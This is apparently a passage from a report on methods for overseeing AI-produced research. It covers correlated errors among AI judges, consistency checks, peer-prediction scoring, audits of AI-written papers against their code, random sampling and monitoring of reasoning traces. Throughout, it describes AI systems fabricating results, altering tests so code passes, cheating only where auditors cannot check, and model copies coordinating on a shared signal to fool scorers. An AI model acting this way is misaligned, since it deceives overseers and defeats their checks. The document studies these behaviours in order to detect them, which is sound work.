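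Knowing a producer's interest can also lead an overseer to reject claims that are true. A company gains from saying its drug works whether or not it does. Suppose a company always makes the claim when it is true and makes it 60% of the time when it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.6, or about 1.7, so the claim is still weak evidence that the drug works. If the company always makes the claim, whether true or false, the ratio falls to 1, and an overseer should keep their earlier belief rather than conclude that the drug doesn't work.

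An admission against the producer's interest is usually stronger evidence than a claim that serves that interest, because a producer has little reason to invent such an admission. An AI system that reports a fault in its own code has probably found a real fault. But the system might gain from reporting a small fault if that makes the overseer less likely to look for a large one.

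## Agreement with other sources and consistency with itself

An overseer who doubts one report can ask another source the same question. If the sources agree, the overseer may become more confident without understanding the work or fully trusting either of them. But sources can also agree because one copied the other, or because both make the same mistake.

Goldman illustrates the problem with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from a thousand followers who share it, even though each follower is as reliable as the guru. Similarly, a rumour doesn't become more credible when four people repeat it if they all heard it from the same person.

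Suppose Ann and Ben both believe a claim H. Write A for Ann's believing it and B for Ben's. The probability that both believe it is the probability that Ann does, multiplied by the probability that Ben does given that Ann does. The likelihood ratio for their agreement is therefore:

P(A and B | H) / P(A and B | not H) = [P(A | H) / P(A | not H)] × [P(B | A, H) / P(B | A, not H)]

The first bracket is what an overseer learns from Ann alone. The second measures how much more likely Ben is to agree with her when the claim is true than when it is false. If Ben agrees with Ann whatever she says, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so his agreement adds no evidence.

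This can happen even if Ben isn't a slavish follower. If he agrees with 80% of Ann's true beliefs and 80% of her false ones, the bracket is still 1. Goldman calls someone like this a non-discriminating reflector. If Ben agreed with only 20% of her false beliefs, the bracket would be 4, and his agreement would be useful evidence.

According to Goldman, Ben can be more discriminating in two ways. He can reach his belief independently of Ann, for example by running a separate experiment. Or he can listen to Ann's reasons, look for objections she never considered, and agree only after answering them. Either way, he might have rejected the claim if Ann had been wrong to believe it. So an AI reviewer that has read another reviewer's report can still add evidence, provided it would have objected if the report had been wrong.

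Counting experts on each side is a poor way to settle a dispute, because a small group of reliable and fairly independent experts can outweigh a large group that follows a few leaders. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that listeners could assume independence until they had evidence against it. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often learn from the same third person, even if they never influence each other. This seems to apply at least as strongly to AI systems, since developers train them on much of the same text.

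### Three reviewers and one blind spot

Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If they miss errors independently, all three miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that 15% of errors fall in a blind spot that all three reviewers share. Each reviewer still misses 20% of errors, the 15% in the blind spot and another 5% that differ from reviewer to reviewer. About 15% of errors now get past all three, almost nineteen times as many as before. Testing each reviewer separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because each one's score is the same in both cases. The overseer has to compare which errors they miss, for example by planting known mistakes and counting how many get past all three.

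The shared blind spot removes most of the value of the extra reviewers. Suppose a wrong report contains one error and the reviewers always pass a correct report. A pass from one reviewer then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.2, or 5. Three passes have a ratio of 125 if the reviewers are independent, but only about 6.7 if they share the blind spot. An overseer who started out 70% confident should be 92% confident after one pass. After three passes, the overseer should be 99.7% confident if the reviewers are independent, but only 94% confident if they share the blind spot. A hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot would add almost nothing to that 94%.

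Researchers often summarise this loss as an effective number of reviewers. If n reviewers are equally variable and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. They therefore provide as much information about that average as this many independent reviewers:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the example, ρ is about 0.71, so the three reviewers count as about 1.2 independent reviewers. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. The effective number is only a summary, because two groups of reviewers with the same average correlation can still differ in how often all of them are wrong at once.

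### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the output most versions agreed on. If the versions fail independently, the majority will rarely be wrong. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested this assumption of independence. Students at two American universities worked separately from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program for a simulated missile-defence problem.

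Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than would be expected if they failed independently, and eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

This result can occur without copying. When Knight and Leveson later examined the faults with Susan Brilliant, they found that some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the harder parts of the problem. Other mistakes were different but made the programs fail on the same awkward inputs. So reviewers can fail on the same hard cases even if they never communicate and make different mistakes.

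The experiment shows that an overseer can't calculate a group's reliability by multiplying its members' failure rates, even if the members worked separately. Extra versions can still be useful, because voting can catch failures that only one version has.

### How often language models make the same mistake

People usually find agreement convincing because there are many ways to be wrong. If two people independently add up a long column of figures and get the same total, they are probably right, since they would be unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. This reasoning fails if both tend to make the same mistake.

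Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistake. They compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

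Agreement between models is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and they choose wrong answers at random, they are both wrong on 4% of questions, and about 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they are instead both wrong on 10% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, about 8% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

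Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even after allowing for company and architecture. Shared errors also distort the scores when one model grades another. The grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it tends to overrate weaker models, especially ones from its own company. It also tends to underrate stronger models, because it can't recognise right answers to questions it gets wrong.

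Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias. They measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, because two good models will agree often simply by being right. If c is the observed rate of agreement and e is the rate expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, the measure has the form:

similarity = (c − e) / (1 − e)

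In the simplest case, agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree 91% of the time, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure, CAPA, also treats different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

Goel and colleagues found that nine AI judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them by this measure, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% against 41%). They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

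### Panels of judges worth about two

If models share errors, a panel of AI judges will be less reliable than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by a majority of 100 people counted as correct.

The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. In a simulation that allowed for some questions being harder, the majority vote of independent judges with the same accuracy was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, which is good but still leaves about one in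 eleven wrong.

Some of these errors may come from a shared reading of the task rather than from poor reasoning. In about half of the confusions on the 51 questions, models saw a contradiction where most people didn't. The errors therefore reflect less badly on the models' ability, but nine judges who all read the question in the same unusual way still provide little more than one judgement. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the simulated accuracy.

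More recent models seem to have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), AI judges had to choose the better of two responses to a request. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of one set of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Across a wider group of six leading models, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. Adjusting for how hard each pair was for smaller models made almost no difference.

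Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong, two perfect judges would both appear to be wrong on the same 4% of pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key barely changed the correlation among smaller models. But those models are wrong far more often, so a few bad reference answers affect their correlation less than they would for judges that are right more than 90% of the time.

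Adding five smaller models to the six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes. This didn't always improve the majority vote. On the 400 pairs, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. On 300 pairs about safety, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel was right more often, 71.3% of the time compared with 68.0%.

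### A different reviewer or a better one

An overseer who can add only one reviewer may have to choose between one that is more accurate and one whose mistakes are more different. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that helps with this choice. If two reviewers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is:

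p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two reviewers each have a 20% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims get past both reviewers. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving both error rates reduces it to 4.2%, so in this case improving accuracy helps more.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same thing when they tested pairs drawn from 15 open models. Besides the models' answers, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, choosing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4%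 to 8.9%.

Probes also did better than the models' own answers, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the answers. This suggests that probing two similar models doesn't by itself give an overseer two independent opinions.

These studies use questions with a few fixed answers because shared errors are then easy to count. Reviewers of research can go wrong in many more ways, so they may be less likely to make the same false claim, but they may also be more likely to overlook the same missing experiment. The measurements are good reason not to assume that AI reviewers are independent, but an overseer can't use them to predict how correlated the reviewers' errors will be on a research report.

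### Ten papers with one assumption

Pieces of evidence can share an error even if different researchers produced them carefully. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming. Together the papers seem to make scheming very unlikely, but all ten may depend on the persona selection model, a theory that an AI assistant's behaviour is best understood as that of a character the underlying model learned to portray. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers could mislead readers in the same direction.

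Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that if the theory is right, each paper is certain to be reassuring about a safe system and has a 50% chance of being reassuring about a scheming one. Someone who treated the papers as independent would multiply ten ratios of 2 and get 1,024. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case every paper will be reassuring whether or not the system is scheming. The probability of ten reassuring papers about a scheming system is then:

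0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

The true likelihood ratio is therefore about 9.9. An overseer who started with a 20% probability of scheming should lower it to about 2.5%. Treating the papers as independent would wrongly lower it to about 0.02%. Another thousand papers based on the same theory could not raise the ratio above 10. Reducing the doubt about the theory from 10% to 5% would raise the ratio to almost 20, so the overseer should test the theory instead of commissioning an eleventh paper.

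Bowkis and colleagues describe three sources of such dependence. AI researchers may share weights and training data, human reviewers may share biases, and the research itself may use common methods and assumptions. Some of these links are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique, but others may be unknown. The links can also change suddenly. If a new system learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed AI systems couldn't do this would fail at the same time.

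Relying on a few key papers would make the dependence easier to understand, but if an AI agent chose them, the overseer would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking agents to produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. The overseer could score these by how well another agent can use them to predict the original papers' conclusions. This would make the evidence easier for people to check, but studies that summarise the old papers well could also repeat the assumption those papers share.

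### Contradictions that need no answer key

An overseer can sometimes find an error by comparing a producer's answers with each other. If a forecaster gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and its negation a probability of 0.5, at least one number must be wrong, because the two should add up to 1. Suppose the forecaster paid 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket would pay out, so the forecaster would lose 10 cents either way.

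*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes using such contradictions to test systems that may be better than any human judge. People may not know the best move in a chess position, but they know that two equivalent positions should have the same value. For example, turning the board by 90 degrees doesn't change a position's value if there are no pawns and nobody can castle. The researchers found that a chess engine sometimes gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions.

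The researchers also found contradictions in other areas. GPT-4 forecast that some sports records would improve and then worsen, which can't happen to a record. In a test of legal judgement, an AI system granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the person's criminal record.

A contradiction between two answers shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one or how much the error matters. A chess engine that contradicts itself in some unusual positions may still beat every human player. A similar fault could be much more serious in a system that decides on bail or assesses whether another AI system is safe.

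*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies the idea to predictions about future events, which nobody can mark until the events happen. Its checks include:

- Negation: the chances that it will and won't rain must add up to 1.
- Paraphrase: two wordings of the same question must get the same probability.
- Consequence: a team can't be more likely to win a final than to reach it.
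- And/or: the probabilities of two events must add up to the probability that at least one happens plus the probability that both do. If the chance of rain is 50% on Monday, 40% on Tuesday and 60% on at least one of the days, the chance of rain on both must be 30%.

More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate in that study, so consistency can give an early indication of quality when a question won't be settled for years. But a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes all four of these checks without knowing anything about the world. A check on the chance of two events both happening would catch this forecaster. If the first has a 50% chance, and the second has a 50% chance given the first, the chance of both must be 25%, not 50%. No consistency check would catch a forecaster that reasons perfectly from a false belief.

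Consistency might also become a weaker sign of accuracy if developers trained systems to be consistent. A system that gives two contradictory answers can become consistent by changing the right one as easily as the wrong one.

### Errors that two models share

Gorbett and colleagues extend consistency checks to pairs of models. They ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, which an overseer can detect without knowing any arithmetic.

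Suppose the overseer tests both models on 100 pairs of statements, and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true statement. The overseer can count these 6 double contradictions without an answer key, and so knows that the models share an error on at least 6% of the pairs. Gorbett and colleagues call this figure the consistency floor. This floor holds whether or not the models' errors are independent, but only if every pair contains one true and one false statement.

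The other 4 errors are harder to find if both models reject the true statement in those pairs. The models then agree that 61 is the larger number, and neither contradicts itself. An overseer who doesn't know which number is larger can't tell this from agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip, and prove that no analysis of the verdicts can reveal it without some assumption about which statements are true.

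In the experiments, after correction for the models' habit of saying yes, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their answers, depending on the dataset. For probes trained on both statements in each pair, the range was 5% to 77%. The check works worst for systems that rarely contradict themselves, which are often the ones an overseer would most like to use. Such systems can share many errors and still have a floor close to zero.

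### What two disagreeing graders reveal

Disagreement can also reveal errors without an answer key. Two people who give different answers to a question with one right answer can't both be right, while two who give the same answer may both be right or both be wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this difference to build an alarm that sounds when the graders can't all be as accurate as the overseer requires.

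In the paper's example, a panel of people and GPT-4 compared the same 25 pairs of chatbot answers and said whether answer A was better, answer B was better or they were tied. The panel chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times. GPT-4 chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. Could both graders be right on more than two-thirds of the pairs in every category?

GPT-4 chose A only 4 times, so it could be right on more than two-thirds of the true A's only if there were at most 5 of them. By the same reasoning, the panel's 10 choices of B allow at most 14 true B's, and GPT-4's 3 ties allow at most 4 true ties. These limits add up to 23, but there were 25 pairs, so whatever the right answers are, at least one grader must be right on two-thirds or less of at least one category. An overseer who required more than two-thirds accuracy in every category could detect this failure without judging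 any of the chatbot answers.

Corrada-Emmanuel gives a stricter result, that the alarm would sound for any requirement above 46%. The method is sound, but the totals don't seem to support this result. If the right answers were 6 A's, 15 B's and 4 ties, both graders could be right on at least two-thirds of every category and still have given the totals above.

The alarm can't identify which grader is at fault. It also requires each question to have a right answer, which comparisons between chatbots may not have. As Corrada-Emmanuel points out, it can never detect an error that all the graders share. An overseer could make the alarm go off less often by choosing graders that agree more, without making any of them more accurate.

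### Rewarding reports that predict other reports

So far the overseer has only compared the reports. The overseer could also reward reviewers based on the comparison, in the hope of making honesty their best strategy. The simplest way is to reward them for agreeing, but this can punish a reviewer who notices a fault that others may miss.

Suppose reviewers report a fault in 10% of papers, and when one reviewer finds a fault, a second has a 40% chance of reporting one too. A reviewer who finds a fault but is paid only for agreement would do better to report "fine", since that will match the second report 60% of the time.

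Peer prediction removes this incentive by scoring a report on how well it predicts another report. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser described such a method in 2005. In the example, the scorer treats "fault" as a prediction that the second reviewer has a 40% chance of reporting a fault, and "fine" as a prediction of about 7%, which is how often the second reviewer reports a fault when the first doesn't. The penalty is the square of the difference between the prediction and the second reviewer's report, counting "fault" as 1 and "fine" as 0.

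A reviewer who has found a fault believes that the true chance is 40%. If the second reviewer is honest, the expected penalties are:

reporting "fault": 0.4 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.4)² = 0.24

reporting "fine": 0.4 × (1 − 0.07)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.07)² ≈ 0.35

Reporting the fault is therefore better, even though the second reviewer will probably disagree. The scorer doesn't need to know whether the paper has a fault, but does need to know how the two reviewers' findings are usually related. The argument also assumes that the second reviewer is honest.

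### Scoring reports by shared information

This idea is harder to apply to long texts, because nobody can list every possible review and its probability. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, suggest asking an AI critic a simpler question, whether two reports seem to be about the same source.

The method starts with reports by several AI agents on many sources, such as articles they have summarised or papers they have reviewed. The critic sees pairs of reports. Some are real pairs, in which two agents reported on the same source, and others are shuffled pairs, in which they reported on different sources. If TPR is the share of real pairs that the critic recognises and TNR is the share of shuffled pairs that it correctly rejects, the score is:

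score = TPR + TNR − 1

A critic that recognises 90% of real pairs and rejects 80% of shuffled ones gives a score of 0.7. If the reports were so vague that they could describe any source, the critic would have to guess, and the score would be about 0.

The score is a lower bound on a quantity called total variation mutual information. If P(x, y) is the probability that two agents produce reports x and y about the same source, and P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of each report separately, this quantity is:

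I = ½ Σ |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)|

The measure is zero if one agent's report doesn't help predict the other's. Robertson and Koyejo chose it partly because it can't exceed 1. They prove that for some unbounded measures, including the standard one in information theory, an overseer who assumes nothing about the reports may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the amount of information to be certified.

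The guarantee against manipulation comes from the data-processing inequality, which also limits what polishing a report can add to a finding. If an agent changes its report using only what it learned from the source, the change can't increase the information the report shares with another agent's report. Omitting a result or inventing one in its place will usually reduce that information. So an agent paid according to the true amount of shared information can't gain by distorting its report in this way.

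Under the guarantee, an agent can still be dishonest without lowering its score. If it swapped "sound" and "flawed" in every verdict, it would preserve all the information, since a reader who knew about the swap could recover the original verdicts. The score measures how much information two reports share, which can be high even if both are false.

Robertson and Koyejo tested the method on ten datasets of translations, summaries and peer reviews. They instructed GPT-4o-mini to act as about 30 kinds of agent. Some reported faithfully or changed only the style, while others distorted the content or made little effort. On all ten datasets, the method's scores clearly separated agents that preserved information from agents that didn't. When the same model judged quality directly, its scores did this on only four datasets without the source and on nine with it.

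The method did less well on individual items. The researchers measured how often it scored a pair of faithful reports above a pair in which one report was problematic. It did so 70% to 77% of the time for translations and summaries, but only 54% for peer reviews, where guessing would give 50%. Peer review is the closest of these tasks to judging research, so the method doesn't yet seem reliable enough for deciding whether to trust a particular review.

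Direct judgement of peer reviews could be much worse. Some agents wrote reviews that systematically misdescribed a paper's method. Without access to the paper, the AI judge rated these fakes about as highly as the faithful AI reviews, and far above human referees' reviews. The fakes scored lower than the faithful reviews on the "same source" question.

Robertson and Koyejo also tried to disrupt the method by making superficial changes to the reports, such as altering capital letters or adding fixed strings of characters. On the one dataset with detailed results for these tests, the method still ranked 71% to 76% of pairs correctly, compared with 54% to 67% for the judge that saw the source. However, these were fixed changes, not the work of an agent trained to raise its score. The researchers didn't test an agent that fills its report with details from the source, however trivial, to make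 it easier to match with others. They expect this could raise the score while making the report less useful.

### When the sources agree on a falsehood

Peer prediction assumes that the agents don't coordinate on what to report. Suppose two AI reviewers agree to call a paper flawed if its title begins with a vowel, and sound otherwise. Their verdicts will match perfectly and vary from paper to paper, so each verdict gives a lot of information about the other. A scorer that looks only at the verdicts will reward the reviewers highly, though neither has read more than the title. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the reviewers are adding a shared signal instead of just altering what each learned separately.

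Isolating agents would make such a plan harder to arrange, but supposedly isolated agents have sometimes communicated. Copies of the same model may not need to communicate. If each copy can work out which rule or excuse the others would find most obvious, all of them may choose it independently.

The same possibility makes it less effective to expose a false story by questioning witnesses separately. Two people who invent an alibi may agree to say they were at a restaurant but forget to agree on who sat by the window, so an investigator can catch them by asking each of them about it. This works because two people are unlikely to invent the same detail, but two copies of a model might well do so, since they have the same weights and may be answering the same question with the same information.

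An unexpected question is still useful if an overseer can check the answer against something outside the model. The restaurant may have a booking record or a camera, and an AI system's account of an experiment may imply that a certain file exists or that a rerun will give a certain result. Comparing sources that give the same coherent but false account may never expose it, but each additional detail that an overseer can check elsewhere is another chance to find that it is false.

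## Checking how the work was done

An AI system that has really run an experiment usually leaves code, data files and logs behind, and an overseer can compare its report with them. Besides this record of actions, the overseer may be able to inspect the text the system wrote while it was working and the activity inside the model:

- The recorded actions are the commands the system ran, the code and data it used, and the logs and results it got. They can reveal failed runs that the report leaves out, a test that the system altered until its program passed, or a number that no experiment produced.
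- The reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. It can reveal why the system did something, for example that it altered the test because it couldn't fix the program.
- The internal activity is the set of numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. It can reveal things that the model neither did nor wrote down, such as that it had recognised a situation as a test.

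Software outside the model can record its actions, so an overseer can trust that record without having to trust the model. But the model writes its own reasoning trace and can leave things out. Its internal activity is probably harder for it to falsify, but also much harder for people to read.

### Papers checked against their own code and logs

FARS, short for Fully Automated Research System, is a team of AI agents that chooses a question in AI research, plans and runs experiments, and writes a paper about them without human help. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's first public run, in which it produced 166 papers in 417 hours and saved the plans, code, logs and raw results for each one.

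Volunteers with experience of peer review then compared the papers with these records. They looked for eight kinds of problem, including invented citations, results that no experiment supported, methods that didn't match the code, and numbers that contradicted each other. Fifty-five people wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. In 47 reviews, covering 39 papers (28%), the reviewer recorded a violation of research integrity. Reviewers reported fabricated results in 21 reviews and invented methods or comparisons in 22. The most common complaint, made in 64 reviews, was about flaws in experimental design, such as unfair comparisons or the omission of unfavourable runs.

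Reviewers recorded violations in 43.5% of the reviews that gave the lowest rating, but in only 2% of those that gave the highest rating any paper received. Tang and colleagues conclude that violations are concentrated in the weakest papers. But a reviewer who finds an invented result will presumably lower the rating because of it, so these figures don't show that a paper that looks good is likely to be honest. Tang and colleagues also write that the audit reliably caught the gravest problems, but they can't know this because nobody knows how many problems the reviewers missed. Planting known errors would have let them estimate that number. The audit also wasn't fully independent, because two of the people who built FARS are listed as reviewers.

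Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) automated a narrower check in *FABSCORE*. They gave a coding agent 144 AI-written papers and the accompanying code. The agent listed every numerical result, looked for it in the code and logs, and ran the code if reading it wasn't enough. *FABSCORE* counts any mismatch between a paper and its code or results as a fabrication, even if it was unintended. By this definition, 21.2% of 6,978 claims were fabricated, 50.0% were verified, and the agent couldn't settle the rest. Human experts checked the 144 fabrications the agent had found in 30 of the papers and agreed with 142, but they didn't look for any it had missed.

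Some of these fabrications would be very hard to find by reading the paper. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, give or take 4.5%. It defined this as the share of attempts in which an agent reached its goal, but the code started from 0.85 and added random noise. At the conference that received this paper, the AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 13.8% of the fabricated claims that the coding agent found. Most reviews that raised such concerns had noticed a contradiction within the paper, and very few had compared the paper with its code.

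The 30 FARS papers in this collection did much better than the others, with only 0.4% of their claims fabricated, all in 3 papers. In one of these, FARS reported a difference of about 10 percentage points when its own results file recorded 2.2. The low rate is compatible with the volunteers' findings because the coding agent checked only numbers and figure labels, while the volunteers also judged citations, methods and experimental design.

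AI systems sometimes report calculations they never ran. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) confirms ten such answers by language models. The researchers found them by searching for certain kinds of wording, so there may have been more. An overseer with a log of everything the model ran could identify these cases at once.

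*VeriLoop* (2026) points out that a script will pass a check that only confirms that every step finished and every file is present, even if the script uses the wrong formula, substitutes made-up data when the real data fail to load, or contradicts its own logs.

### Running the experiment again

An overseer who doesn't trust the logs can have a second party rerun the experiment. The second party should start with a clean machine, use the producer's code and data, and compare its results with the reported ones. It may have to fix a file path or install missing software, but it must not change the method, because it would then be testing a different experiment.

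In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 188 projects by an automated research system, using AI agents to rerun the experiments and people to check the outcomes. They had to exclude 92 projects at the start, 79 because the data or the trained model wasn't available and 13 because the code or the report was missing. Only 33 of the remaining 96 reproduced their reported numbers. Many of the failures had practical causes such as broken code or missing files. In one project, the file that should have contained a trained model was a web page. A failed rerun therefore often gave no reason to think that the original result was false.

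A successful rerun can also mislead. Of the 33 projects that reproduced their numbers, 8 had code that didn't match the report. One report credited an improvement to one way of adding information to the data, but the code used another. Rerunning that code reproduces the reported number, but the report's explanation of it is still wrong. Someone or something therefore needs to read the code as well as rerun it. In Shen and colleagues' system, reading the code caught seven of the eight mismatches.

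Reading the records also comes first because it takes less effort than a new run and is often enough. In 86% of the cases where Chen and colleagues found that a paper had misreported its results, the paper contradicted a log or results file that the system had already saved. Only 10% of the cases required a new run to detect.

Neither check will find a mistake that the report describes accurately. If a project trains a model on the wrong data and its report names that data, the report will match the code and a rerun will give the same result. A team that designed its own experiment to answer the same question might find the mistake, but this takes much more work than a rerun.

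### Checking a random sample

An overseer who can't afford to check everything can check a random sample. Suppose an AI system hands in 200 results, of which 10 are unsound, and the overseer checks 20. The chance that all 10 unsound results fall among the 180 unchecked ones is:

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34

The overseer therefore has about a 66% chance of catching at least one. Checking 40 results would raise this to about 90%.

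Finding nothing wrong in the sample of 20 is only moderate evidence that all 200 results are sound. A clean sample is certain if all the results are sound and has a 34% chance if 10 are unsound, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.34, or about 2.9. An overseer who began 70% confident that all were sound, and thought the only alternative was that 10 were unsound, should now be about 87% confident.

One condition for this calculation is that the auditor can tell whether each sampled result is sound. If the auditor recognises an unsound result only half the time, the chance of catching at least one drops from 66% to about 40%. For the hard-to-supervise work that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, an auditor might recognise far fewer, and a larger sample wouldn't help with mistakes the auditor can never recognise.

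The producer must also be unable to predict the sample. If it can predict which 20 results the overseer will check, it can make sure those are sound, and the check will catch nothing. Even partial knowledge helps, since a system that has learned that auditors always check the main table can take shortcuts in the appendix. The overseer should therefore draw the sample only after the producer has handed in all 200 results with their records. A hash or signature can show that the records haven't changed since.

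Random auditing is good at catching common faults but often misses rare ones. If only one of the 200 results is unsound, a sample of 20 has a 10% chance of including it. That may be acceptable when each result matters about equally, but not when a single false result could lead a developer to release a dangerous system. The overseer should always check the most important results and sample from the rest.

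A small chance of an audit can still discourage cheating. Suppose an overseer checks 10% of results, and the producer gains 1 point for a false result that goes unchecked but loses L points for one that is checked. Cheating then gains 0.9 − 0.1L points on average, which is negative when L is more than 9. For an AI system, the points would be rewards during training, and the system might learn to cheat only on results that auditors can't confirm or refute.

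### Rewarding the steps instead of the answer

Developers can also reward a model during training for good steps instead of a good final answer. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a nonprofit research lab, argued for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They wanted AI systems to do long tasks as a series of steps that people could understand and judge. If a model is rewarded only for results, people have to trust it whenever they can't measure the result, and it has an incentive to game whatever measure they use. A model that does each step well should still be useful on questions whose answers nobody will know for decades.

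In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding final answers with rewarding reasoning steps on primary-school mathematics problems. Rewarding final answers produced about as many right answers and needed less human labelling. But models can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, and the researchers needed either feedback on the steps or a learned judge that imitated such feedback to prevent this. Their best method reduced the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

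Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions as good, bad or neutral. The team trained one judge on these labels and another on whether the final answers were right. A model then wrote many solutions to each problem, and each judge chose the one it rated highest. The judge trained on steps chose a solution with the right answer for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the one trained on answers. The test measured how well the judges chose among solutions, not what a model learns from training on their scores.

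Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so other researchers soon automated it. *Math-Shepherd*, which Peiyi Wang and colleagues published in late 2023, had a model continue a partial solution several times and scored the last step by how often the continuations reached the right answer. If 6 out of 8 do, the step scores 0.75. No person has to understand the step anymore, but the method rewards steps for leading to the right answer rather than for being valid, so it loses much of what Ought wanted.

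The most influential reasoning models then went back to rewarding answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its R1 model mainly by rewarding correct final answers. It had tried rewarding steps but gave up because steps were hard to define and hard to check, and the model could easily exploit a learned judge. The same year, MONA applied Ought's idea to agents by rewarding each action according to an overseer's approval. But for tasks with checkable answers, a model's long reasoning is now mostly whatever helped it get the answer right. Training doesn't necessarily reward that reasoning for being valid, easy to follow, or accurate about what the model is doing.

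### How much a reasoning trace reveals

A reasoning trace can still be very informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it would get round the tests. A second AI model caught 95% of cases of two common kinds of cheating when it read the traces as well as the actions, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions.

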